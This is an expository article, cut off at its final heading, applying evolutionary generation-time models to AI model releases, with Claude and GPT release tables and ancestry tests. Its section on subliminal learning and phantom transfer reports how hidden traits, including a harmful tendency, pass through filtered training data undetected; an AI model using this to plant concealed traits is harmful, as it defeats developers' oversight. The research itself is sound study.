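# Model releases as generations in evolutionary models of AI

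## What a generation is in biology and what AI systems copy

In biology, a generation is one round of reproduction, from the origin of a parent to the origin of its offspring. Most mathematical models of evolution measure time in generations rather than days or years. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed these models because AI developers also copy things, change the copies and keep the ones that do well. Using these equations requires a generation length, but no event in an AI system's development obviously corresponds to a birth. Its developer occasionally releases a new version, retrains the current one between releases, edits the written instructions that steer it, and starts and stops running copies all day. The same equation can give answers that differ by orders of magnitude in calendar time, depending on which of these events a modeller uses to mark a new generation.

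### Selection and inheritance

Biologists count generations because inheritance happens at reproduction. An animal receives its genes once, at conception, and any advantage they confer shows up in the number of offspring it has over its life. Inheritance and selection can therefore both be measured per generation, and a modeller needs to know how long a generation lasts only to work out dates.

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) contains the most widely cited statement of what natural selection requires. Lewontin drew three conditions from Darwin: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in their reproductive success (heredity). A population evolves while all three conditions hold.

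Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that this version of heredity is too strict. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings an advantage by then. Selection needs heritable variation in some trait, meaning differences between individuals that pass to their offspring.

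Lewontin's conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, genetic or otherwise, and he counted cultural inheritance as sufficient. He also applied the conditions to single molecules. In experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, RNA multiplied in a test tube with the help of a copying enzyme. One mutant's only advantage was that it copied faster when the experimenters added an inhibitor, doubling in 2.0 minutes while ordinary RNA took 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute.

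Two of Godfrey-Smith's clarifications matter for anything that engineers build. Variation does not have to be random, although selection may explain less of the outcome when something else directs the variation. He also sees no theoretical importance in the line between natural and artificial selection, so a process can still qualify when humans do the selecting. Reproduction is harder to leave out. He imagines a population in which no one reproduces and disease kills one type faster than another. The mix of types changes, but he largely accepts the view that such culling is only one part of natural selection.

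### Three measures of generation time

Two numbers describe how fast a population grows. The net reproductive rate, R0, is the average number of offspring one individual leaves over its life; the population grows if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. The growth rate, r, measures the same growth against the calendar: after a time t the population has multiplied by e^(rt). Generation time, T, connects the two, and Caswell, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis*, list three measures of it in common use:

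- the time the population takes to grow by the factor R0, which gives T = ln(R0)/r;
- the average age gap between parents and their offspring, taken over all the births in a population whose mix of ages has settled down;
- the average age at which a cohort, a group that starts life together, produces its offspring.

An invented life table shows that these can differ. In it, an organism always survives to three months, has one offspring at one month and four more at three months, and then dies.

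| Age in months | Share still alive | Offspring at that age | Age × offspring | Offspring ÷ 2^age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 1/2 |
| Total | | 5 | 13 | 1 |

R0 is 5. The growth rate comes from the Euler–Lotka equation, the standard link between a life table and population growth. In this equation, the offspring at each age are divided by the monthly growth factor raised to the power of that age, and the results must add up to 1. The last column shows that a growth factor of 2 satisfies the equation, so the population doubles every month and r is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month.

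The population then takes ln 5 / ln 2, or 2.32 months, to grow by a factor of R0. A cohort produces its offspring at an average age of 13/5, or 2.6 months. The average age gap between parents and offspring is only 2.0 months, because one-month-olds and three-month-olds contribute equal numbers of births. Each three-month-old has four times as many offspring as a one-month-old, but in a population that doubles monthly, the three-month-olds' cohort is a quarter the size.

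In a growing population, early reproducers are over-represented among everyone's ancestors. In *The two-clock problem in population dynamics*, Öcal and Stumpf (2025) prove a general version of this, that ln(R0)/r in a growing population is never shorter than the average gap along surviving lineages (lines of descent). The three measures coincide when every individual reproduces at one fixed age, and nearly coincide when the population is barely growing. The plainest meaning of T is the average gap between the origin of a parent and the origin of its offspring, but Caswell and colleagues prefer the cohort measure because it describes an individual over its lifetime.

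All three measures assume that somebody has already decided which events are births. Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre (2013), in *A General Formula for the Generation Time*, make that decision an explicit input. They draw a life cycle as a set of stages connected by arrows and mark some of the arrows as reproductive. The generation time, T, is the average time between one marked arrow and the next along a typical line of descent. For the teasel, a flowering plant with four reproductive arrows, T is 2.91 years. If the arrow for a medium-sized plant growing into a large one were also marked, the formula would give 1.9 years for the same plant. Marking that arrow would be an obvious mistake, but many plants also reproduce by splitting, and Bienvenu and colleagues say that the arrow for splitting may count as reproductive or not depending on the biological question.

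### When generations overlap

The simplest models assume discrete generations, in which all the parents reproduce together and die before their offspring reproduce. Annual plants, such as basil, and many insects come close to this, so "generation 12" refers to a definite set of individuals. In most species, generations overlap. Grandparents, parents and children live at the same time, and some families go through four generations in the time others go through three. Godfrey-Smith writes that in a population like the human one, individuals have generations but the population as a whole does not.

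He gives a case in which selection does not appear at all in the discrete picture. Individuals of types A and B each split into two offspring of their own type, so R0, the number of offspring per individual, is 2 for both. But A splits after one day and B after two. Starting from one of each, there are sixteen As and four Bs after four days.

Öcal and Stumpf show that, in the long run, the number of generations along a typical surviving lineage approaches the elapsed time divided by the average gap between parent and offspring. A modeller can therefore work in generations and convert to calendar time at the end, even when generations overlap. But the proof applies to the limit of long times and steady growth, so it gives much weaker guarantees for a lineage only a few generations old.

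### How fast a population changes

Biologists usually measure selection on a trait that an individual either has or lacks with the selection coefficient, s, the proportional reproductive advantage of one type over the other per generation. With s = 0.1, carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 10 per cent each generation. At that rate, a trait that starts in 1 per cent of the population needs about 48 generations to spread to half of it.

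Experiments on microbial growth usually measure the difference between two growth rates, per hour or per day. Multiplying that difference by the generation time T gives the advantage per generation. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, complained that many published results do not allow this conversion, even though nobody doubted what a generation was in those experiments. A selection coefficient per hour for a gut bacterium cannot be compared directly with one per day for a nematode worm, and six of the nine articles he examined gave too little information to recover the coefficient either per unit of time or per generation. A common shortcut, dividing one growth rate by the other, overstates selection per generation by a factor of about 1.44 in organisms that reproduce by splitting in two.

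A type can gain an advantage by leaving more offspring or by leaving them sooner. In the formula that Öcal and Stumpf derive, the advantage s from small changes is roughly the proportional gain in offspring plus the growth rate r times the reduction in generation time. If the population is not growing, r is zero and reproducing sooner brings no advantage.

Many traits vary by degree, and for these biologists use the breeder's equation:

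response per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the trait's average after selection, with each individual weighted by its reproductive success, minus its average before selection. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation that comes from inherited differences. The response is how far the average moves from one generation to the next.

Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2019), in *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, applied the equation to wild red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, where calves are now born earlier in the year. The heritability of calving date was 0.17, and the selection differential was 1.37 days towards earlier birth. From these they predicted a shift of about a quarter of a day per generation, or 0.031 days per year, which implies a generation of roughly eight years. The predicted shift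 over the 45 years of the study was 1.45 days.

The deer's calving dates moved by 12.3 days. A separate estimate from their pedigrees attributed 2.1 days of this to genetic change, but its margin of error included zero. Some of the remainder was the animals' direct response to warmer temperatures, which is not a genetic change, and about five days remained unexplained. A population can change a good deal without evolving much if most of the change happens within lifetimes and isn't inherited.

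Heritability and the selection differential both describe a particular round of reproduction. A modeller who shortens the generation but keeps the old values for the other two will calculate the wrong speed of evolution. Anyone who applies the equation to AI has to measure heritability, the selection differential and generation length on the same copying event.

### What AI systems copy

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the network does better at its task. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, which consists of the trained weights and their architecture, from a system, which consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and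 outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make a model. In pretraining, they train a network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of material, and produces a modified copy of its weights. Once a system is in use, developers often update it by fine-tuning it repeatedly instead of pretraining again.

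In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour without receiving any of its weights. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

Other parts of a system are outside the weights. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before each conversation. An AI agent is a model with added tools and code that let it pursue a goal over many steps. Many agents have a memory, which consists of stored text or files that the agent reads and rewrites between sessions while its weights stay fixed. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company may run thousands of instances of the same weights at once, and anything an instance works out during a task is lost when the instance stops, unless it has been saved.

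Nearly all of this gets copied, but by different routes and at different times.

| What passes on | What the copy receives | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, unaltered | The whole trained model | An operator starts an instance |
| Weights, then fine-tuning | The parent's weights with changes | A developer runs further training |
| A teacher's outputs | Part of its behaviour, none of its weights | A developer trains a student model |
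| System prompt and agent code | The same text, or an edited version | An operator deploys or revises the system |
| Agent memory | Notes from earlier sessions | A new session opens the stored files |

Pretraining from scratch is not in the table because it copies no weights. A predecessor may still greatly influence a new model made this way, through the training data, the code and the developer's experience, and users may know the new model as the next version.

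In an animal, conception passes on the genes, starts a new body and begins a new generation all at once. In an AI system, the weights may stay the same for months while an agent's memory changes many times a day, and an instance may last only one conversation. Which event, if any, should take the place of a birth in the equations, a change in the weights, a change in memory or the start of an instance?

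## Testing whether an event counts as a generation

The number of generations in a year depends heavily on which event counts as one. For example, the developer of a hypothetical assistant releases a new model every 12 months and fine-tunes the current one every week. The assistant rewrites its memory once a day, and each session with a user lasts one hour. If sessions run back to back, a year contains one release, 52 fine-tuning runs, 365 memory rewrites and 8,760 sessions.

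A modeller who wants to treat any of these events as a generation can put four questions to it, in this order:

1. Does the event make a new individual that inherits from an identifiable parent?
2. Do siblings differ in ways that their own offspring will inherit?
3. Do those differences affect how many descendants each sibling leaves?
4. Do the selection coefficient, mutation rate and death rate in the evolutionary model all refer to that same event?

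The order matters because each question depends on the answer to the one before it. Nobody can compare siblings before deciding what the parent is, and a selection coefficient has no meaning if the siblings have no inherited differences.

### A new individual with a parent

An event that only alters an existing individual is growth, and counting growth as birth makes generations look too short. The shorter generation time for the teasel came from this mistake. The mistake is easier to make with software, because a developer can either overwrite a file or save the altered version beside the original. The modeller therefore has to say what an individual is. Rewriting an agent's memory creates no new individual if an individual is a set of weights, but it might if an individual is an agent together with its memory.

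The new individual also needs at least one parent. Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, which gives the resulting model two or more parents. If a model has no parent, there is no gap to measure, so T is undefined. Such a model is more like an immigrant, which adds to the population and may change its make-up but doesn't descend from it.

Which model counts as the parent can depend on the trait being studied. The teacher of a distilled student is its parent in a study of how models refuse requests, but not in a study of damage to particular weights, because the student receives none of those weights.

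### Differences that offspring inherit

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways in which a language model could reproduce. The method that takes the fewest resources is to copy the file that holds the model's weights. Every copy is exact, so the population grows but cannot evolve. In another method, a small model writes out a program that trains its offspring. The model makes occasional errors as it writes, and later generations can inherit them.

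If an event fails this test, a model that treats it as a generation describes only growth. If every copy becomes two each day, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten days. R0, r and T all have values, and the forecast may be useful to someone budgeting for computers. But all 1,024 copies are the same, so no type can become more common as another becomes rarer.

Differences that siblings acquire but cannot pass on, such as the red deer's response to warmer weather, don't help. To check for inheritance, a modeller needs to follow three generations: a parent, offspring that differ from one another, and their own offspring.

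### Differences that affect the number of descendants

A population can change a great deal without selection. In a small population, some lines die out by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. The copying process can also push all the offspring in the same direction.

Suppose a developer keeps ten versions of a model for ten customers and retrains each version once a month on material that makes its answers 5 per cent shorter each time. After a year the average answer is 46 per cent shorter. Every version has left one successor each month, so the selection differential is zero. A modeller who attributed the change to selection would wrongly infer that short answers gave a version an advantage, and a forecast based on that advantage would fail as soon as the developer changed the training material.

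In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) guarded against this error with a control condition that removed and copied agents at random. The agents' instructions still varied and passed to their offspring, but no version had an advantage. Average accuracy still rose, though not by a statistically significant amount. The Price equation serves a similar purpose mathematically. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) uses it to separate change caused by selection from change that arises when offspring differ from their parents.

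### Parameters on the same clock

An event can pass the first three tests and still give a badly wrong date. Suppose one variant of the invented assistant gains 10 per cent on another with each weekly fine-tuning run. The selection coefficient, s, is then 0.1 per week, and the variant takes 48 generations, or 48 weeks, to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. A modeller who keeps s at 0.1 but counts releases as generations will forecast 48 years, and one who counts sessions will forecast two days.

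The modeller could have changed the clock safely by also changing s. Fifty-two weekly gains of 10 per cent multiply the ratio of the two variants by about 142. Using that as the multiplier per release gives the original forecast of 48 weeks.

The mutation rate (how often offspring differ heritably from their parents) and the death rate need the same care. If the developer retires 2 per cent of variants each week, 35 per cent are left after a year. Applying the 2 per cent once per release instead of once a week would leave 98 per cent.

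In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) acknowledge that a limit they derive depends on what counts as an AI generation. They ask when selection would favour AI systems that help humans, in a population where one failure can hit every system of the same lineage at once. If humans respond only by restoring systems after such failures, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours cannot exceed p/c, where p is the chance of a shared failure in one training-deployment cycle and c is the fraction of a system's resources that helping uses up.

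For example, if p is 2 per cent and c is 10 per cent, the limit is 20 per cent. If cycles become a quarter as long but the number of failures per year stays the same, p drops to about 0.5 per cent. The limit then drops to 5 per cent, unless c has changed too.

### What published models count

Published evolutionary models of AI differ in what they count as an individual and as a generation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) counts training samples as the individuals, while *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats each AI model as a set of beliefs. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) has the broadest definition of reproduction. Wording differs even between two papers by Lo and Zhao dated two days apart, one of which, *Adapting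 the Process of Adaptation* (2026), defines a generation as any cycle that improves a model or an agent.

| Evolutionary model | Individual | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hintze | A small language model | One full training run |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | An agent with its own system prompt | No fixed length; a new agent replaces each one removed |
| Gilestro | One sample in the training data | Training a child model on its parent's output |
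| Harris | A program | One round in which programs design their successors |
| Eicher | An AI model, as a set of beliefs | One round of alignment tests, after which high scorers leave more copies |
| Dalla Riva | A trained model with fixed weights | Fine-tuning, distillation or next-generation training |
| Lo and Zhao, on coexistence | A fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model | One training-deployment cycle, from a few months to a year |
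| Lo and Zhao, on adaptation | A model or agent | One improvement cycle, of no stated length |

A modeller may define an individual to suit the question, so none of these choices is wrong in itself. But results measured in generations cannot be compared across rows. In one example in Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation, each generation learns enough to close a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best available, and passes the improvement on. Removing 99 per cent of the original shortfall in growth takes 22 generations. For the invented assistant, that could be 22 years, weeks, days or hours.

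The disagreement also matters for policy. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) defends its authors' warning about uncontrolled AI evolution against the charge that it overstates how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a reproducible way for regulators to decide when an AI deployment is evolvable enough to need controls. A per-generation threshold would not be reproducible until regulators and developers agreed on what counts as a generation.

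### Three kinds of reproduction in one model

Dalla Riva asks which distinctions a language model must preserve to predict text well. Two situations in the world may call for different text, and a model either responds to them differently or treats them as the same. The trait that evolves is the model's "encoding", the pattern of which situations it separates and which it merges.

The organism is a whole trained model, whose weights stay fixed after deployment. Its fitness is its performance across many benchmarks. It reproduces when a developer fine-tunes it, distils it or trains a next-generation model from it. Weight changes within a single training run count as development, like the growth of an embryo.

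It is reasonable to group these kinds of reproduction together because the chosen trait, an encoding, is a pattern of behaviour, which a distilled student can inherit too. It is less clear which model counts as the parent, since a descendant may inherit weights, architecture, a training recipe or a dataset, among other things. If five earlier models used the same dataset, the definition does not determine which of them is the parent of a sixth.

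Dalla Riva assumes heritable variation, meaning that lineages differ in their encodings, and selection, meaning that developers are more likely to copy or build on those that perform well. With some further assumptions, the population follows the Wright–Fisher model, a standard biological model in which each generation is a random draw from the one before. The draw favours better performers, and a fixed set of probabilities, called the mutation kernel, determines how offspring differ from their parents.

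A Wright–Fisher population changes in steps of one generation. This works well in Dalla Riva's experiments with very small language models, because the experimenter sets the steps. In one experiment, the trait under selection was the fraction of a model's training text that was computer code containing brackets. Selection favoured models that predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

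Commercial developers do not fine-tune, distil and retrain in step with one another, so it is hard to say what a single generation time, T, would mean for them. Even if the invented assistant's developer never distils anything, T has at least three possible values.

If the developer builds each release from the latest fine-tuned weights, a line of descent passes through 52 fine-tuning runs and one release per year, and the average gap between parent and offspring is 6.9 days. If the developer instead builds each release from the previous release and abandons the weekly copies, the average gap over all 53 births in a year is about 14 days. But the weekly copies leave no descendants beyond that year, so the gap on the only surviving line is 12 months.

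The mutation kernel is a further difficulty because a weekly run may change the encoding slightly, while a new release may change most of it. If the step is about a week, the kernel has to mix 52 small changes with one large one each year. That could describe many developers with different release dates fairly well, but it would poorly describe a single developer whose large change always comes at the end of the year. If the step is a year, the kernel includes all the weekly changes and any selection among the weekly copies, so the evolutionary model would count that selection as mutation.

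The length of a generation also affects whether the main prediction has time to come true. Selection should push the population towards encodings that preserve the distinctions its tasks require, but only while those tasks stay roughly the same. Over two years of roughly stable tasks, the assistant goes through two generations if each release counts as one, or 104 if each fine-tuning run does. The prediction is about the long run, so we can infer very little from it about what happens in two generations.

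Dalla Riva offers the framework as a source of hypotheses and controlled experiments, and does not claim that today's commercial AI meets its assumptions. Among the departures the paper considers, deliberate engineering and borrowing between laboratories may only speed the population towards the same result, whereas rapidly changing tasks, or fitness that depends strongly on which competitors are present, can change the result. The paper does not say which kind of departure reproduction at several different speeds is. A modeller could handle it by giving fine-tuning, distillation and retraining their own rates and mutation kernels, as Bienvenu and colleagues draw a separate arrow for each way a plant reproduces. The calculation would then produce T as an average, so the modeller would not have to choose it in advance.

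## Counting each model release as a generation

A modeller who does not want to track several kinds of reproduction can track just one. Model releases are the obvious choice, since developers announce, date and usually number them. In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao make the fullest published case for a generation roughly as long as the time between releases.

### Instances, lineages and cycles

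The individual in Lo and Zhao's model is an instance, which they define as a fixed amount of computing power. A larger model therefore counts as several instances, and the size of the AI population measures computing power rather than the number of models on sale. Instances that share a heritable policy, or way of behaving, form a lineage. A lineage can be a model family or all the products of one training recipe.

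Each generation is one training-deployment cycle. A model in use brings in revenue and attention, which the developer uses to fund instances in the next cycle. Those new instances are the offspring. Suppose a developer's computers hold 1,000 instances and their earnings pay for 1,500 in the next cycle. Each instance then has 1.5 offspring on average, regardless of how much the new model differs from the old one. The developer's design choices determine how faithfully the old model's policy carries over to the new one.

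Humans also reproduce in this model, because Lo and Zhao want to know whether the two populations can survive together. M is the number of AI generations in one human generation. They put it at 25 to 120 today by dividing a human generation of 25 to 30 years by an AI generation of three months to a year.

| Human generation | AI cycle of one year | AI cycle of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | M = 25 | M = 100 |
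| 30 years | M = 30 | M = 120 |

The range is wide mostly because the longest value for the AI cycle is four times the shortest. Lo and Zhao give the cycle length as an approximation and do not derive it from release dates.

M affects how fast AI behaviour changes relative to human lives, and it can also reverse the conclusion about whether selection favours helpful AI systems. In one extension of the model, people either keep skills that do not depend on AI, at some disadvantage to themselves, or rely on AI and leave no children if it fails during their generation. Frequent failures favour people who keep their skills, and a population with more of them can impose heavier penalties on AI systems that do not help humans. With a 0.2 per cent chance of failure in each AI generation, and the model's other example values, the penalties are strong enough to favour helpful systems only if M is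 at least 64, a threshold that three-month release cycles exceed but yearly cycles do not reach.

The reversal depends on every cycle carrying the same 0.2 per cent risk, however short it is. If failures instead happen at a steady rate per year, the chance of one within a human generation is about the same for short and long cycles.

### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

Two large developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish enough dates to check the three-months-to-a-year assumption. Anthropic sells its Claude models in several lines. Haiku is small and cheap, Sonnet and Opus are larger, and Fable, which first appeared in June 2026, costs the most. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

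Most of the Claude dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the rest come from its *Model deprecations*, which lists the status of every model. For GPT, Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) lists the versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes (2026) date GPT-5.5, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's later announcements. The GPT-6 date comes from Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

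| Line | Named versions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4 (14 May 2025*), 4.1 (5 Aug), 4.5 (24 Nov), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 71 days |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.7 (19 Feb 2025*), 4 (14 May*), 4.5 (29 Sep), 4.6 (17 Feb 2026), 5 (30 Jun), 5.5 (28 Sep) | 117 days |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (15 Oct 2025), 5.5 (7 Oct 2026) | 357 days |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 77 days |
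| GPT | 5 (7 Aug 2025), 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5 (23 Apr 2026), 5.6 (9 Jul), 6 (3 Sep), 6.1 (by 26 Oct), 6.2 (17 Nov) | 52 days |

*Date stamp in the model's technical name, which can be a few weeks earlier than the launch.

The interval depends on which of these versions a modeller counts.

| What counts as a release | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Major versions | 391 days, from Claude 4 to Claude 5 | 392 days, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 |
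| All named versions | 37 days across the family, or 71 to 357 days within a line | 52 days |
| Newly pretrained models | Not disclosed | 133 days, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 |

The bottom row has only one interval. According to the web page *GPT 6*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as "a new pre-train" in April 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the first GPT-6 model, credits "big bets across pre-training", among other things, which suggests another new pre-training run but doesn't explicitly state it.

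A common rule of thumb is that generations of AI models are 6 to 18 months apart. Major versions in both families fit this range, at about 13 months apart. The Haiku line also fits, but every other interval in the tables is shorter than six months.

Major versions are a weak basis for a biological clock, however, because developers choose the numbers. OpenAI was testing Astra before it had decided whether to call it GPT-6 or GPT-5.7, according to a news report quoted in *GPT 6*. If it had chosen GPT-5.7, the same weights would have been in use, but the GPT family would have gone well over a year without a major version. Models can also change while their names stay the same. According to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users on 29 October 2026 but left the main GPT-6 model for paying subscribers unchanged.

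The 37-day figure for the whole Claude family is the average gap between releases, not a generation time. Similarly, a couple who have four children in eight years do not have two-year generations. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 six days after Opus 5.5, and it is implausible that Sonnet 5.5 descended from Opus 5.5 in that time. The gap between releases within one line, such as Opus, is a better estimate of generation time, although it assumes that each model descends from the previous one in its line.

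Some of the within-line gaps put M above Lo and Zhao's range. The Opus interval of 71 days gives 129 to 154 model generations per human generation, and the GPT interval of 52 days gives 176 to 211. The slower Sonnet and Haiku lines stay within the range, at 78 to 94 and 26 to 31. Counting major versions gives only 23 to 28. All of these figures assume that developers will keep their present pace for 25 years or more, which is doubtful in such a young industry.

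Even within one model line, releases may be closer together than a full training-deployment cycle. Suppose a developer starts a new model every three months but needs nine months to turn lessons from a deployed model into a new release. It will release a model every three months, and each will build on the one from three releases earlier. The generation time is nine months, so M is 33 to 40, while counting every release as a generation would give 100 to 120.

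Something like this may already happen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The training text from before that cutoff could therefore include little of what people did with Fable 5, though Anthropic could have used it in later stages of training.

### Which model is the parent

A release makes a new individual only if the model inherits something from an identifiable older one. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of the models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. A shared architecture or shared code is not enough. Under this rule, a point release made by further training its predecessor's weights has a parent. If Brockman's description is right, GPT-5.5 has no parent, although its number suggests it came from GPT-5.4.

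Lo and Zhao's definition is looser, because they allow a lineage of systems that share a training recipe. GPT-5.5 could then descend from GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's data, code and methods, and through any outputs of the older model that OpenAI used in training. But it is then hard to say which older model is the parent. For example, a dataset that OpenAI assembled for GPT-5 and has reused ever since would link GPT-5.5 equally to every earlier version trained on it.

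Outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of release a new model is. Fable 5's training data ended in January 2026, and Fable 5.1's ended five months later. The later cutoff is consistent with a new pretraining run, but Anthropic could also have trained the existing weights further on newer text. The change in name from 5 to 5.1 does not show which of these happened.

Someone who has the models' weights can test ancestry better. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that needs no training data or sample outputs. Training pushes the weights of many networks towards a common pattern, so the test subtracts that pattern and compares what remains, block by block. On the paper's benchmarks, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned descendants from independent models, and it also separated the descendants from distilled models. In a case study of ten public models, the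 test correctly identified three as related to Llama 2 and seven as unrelated. It works only for models with compatible structures, and it requires weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for Claude or the main GPT models.

A model can descend through outputs from another company's model. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude Fable 5. If he is right, Kimi K3's parent for many behavioural traits would be a Claude model, and the dates of earlier Kimi releases could not be used to estimate its generation time.

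The timing makes the accusation look doubtful. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports the objection that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too little time to collect outputs, train a model and release it. The available time was even shorter because, according to Anthropic's release notes, the company suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, and began restoring it on 1 July. That left about 24 days of public access before Kratsios spoke.

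### Traits that pass through generated data

A newly pretrained model can still inherit traits from an older one if the developer trains it on the older model's outputs. If those outputs are polite, for example, the new model will probably be polite too. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on traits that have no visible connection to the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

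The basic experiment has a simple design, which *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows closely:

1. The experimenters instruct a model to love owls, which makes it the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They delete any answer that refers to owls, even subtly.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
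5. They fine-tune a control student on numbers from a model that received no instruction about owls.

When the experimenters ask for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues also found that a harmful tendency could pass from teacher to student through filtered data. But transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

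Their explanation for that failure starts from shared weights. Suppose the teacher has the student's starting weights plus a small change, Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. In the simplest version, which measures error by squared differences, one step of training towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of that step in the direction of Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative.

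So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst doesn't move in that direction, whatever the training data are about. If the two models start from different weights, Δ doesn't describe the difference between them and the guarantee doesn't hold.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the starting point a teacher and student model must share in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used families of small models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the training data separately. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than every control did.

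| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

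The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability that the student names the animal. Most of the effect disappears when the student and teacher don't share a base model, but some remains. A point release that starts from its predecessor's weights and learns from its predecessor's outputs resembles the students in the top row, while a newly pretrained model is closer to those at the bottom.

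How the signal travels is only partly clear. Tang and colleagues built lists that matched the teacher's number frequencies but were otherwise random. In the Pythia models, these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. In the OLMo models, they produced 5 to 36 per cent.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust enough to matter much. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, they found that preferences for animals transferred most strongly when the addition was of intermediate size, though that size varied by animal. Transfer vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer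 at any size of addition.

The system prompt also mattered. In one test, a student model named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9 per cent of the time with no system prompt. Before the experiment, it named them 8.9 per cent of the time.

Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. Both results can be correct, since the models and training settings differ. Neither experiment resembles how a large developer builds a release, with many stages of training and data from many sources, so the size of the effect between commercial versions is unknown.

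A student may also inherit a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that students often moved towards colours related to the teacher's favourite. In evolutionary terms, offspring resemble their parent, but some mutations are more likely than others.

Traits pass between unrelated models more easily when the data are ordinary prose. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a set of concise answers carried a bias from one model family to another. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the bias in the data.

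A model of releases therefore needs more than one value for heritability. Suppose, for illustration, that selection favours a trait by 10 points, and that heritability is 0.8 when a release continues the old weights but 0.1 when the developer starts again. The breeder's equation predicts a response of 8 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. Averaging over six point releases and one new pretraining run would give a heritability of 0.7, which badly overestimates how much survives the new run.

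### Release dates and birth dates

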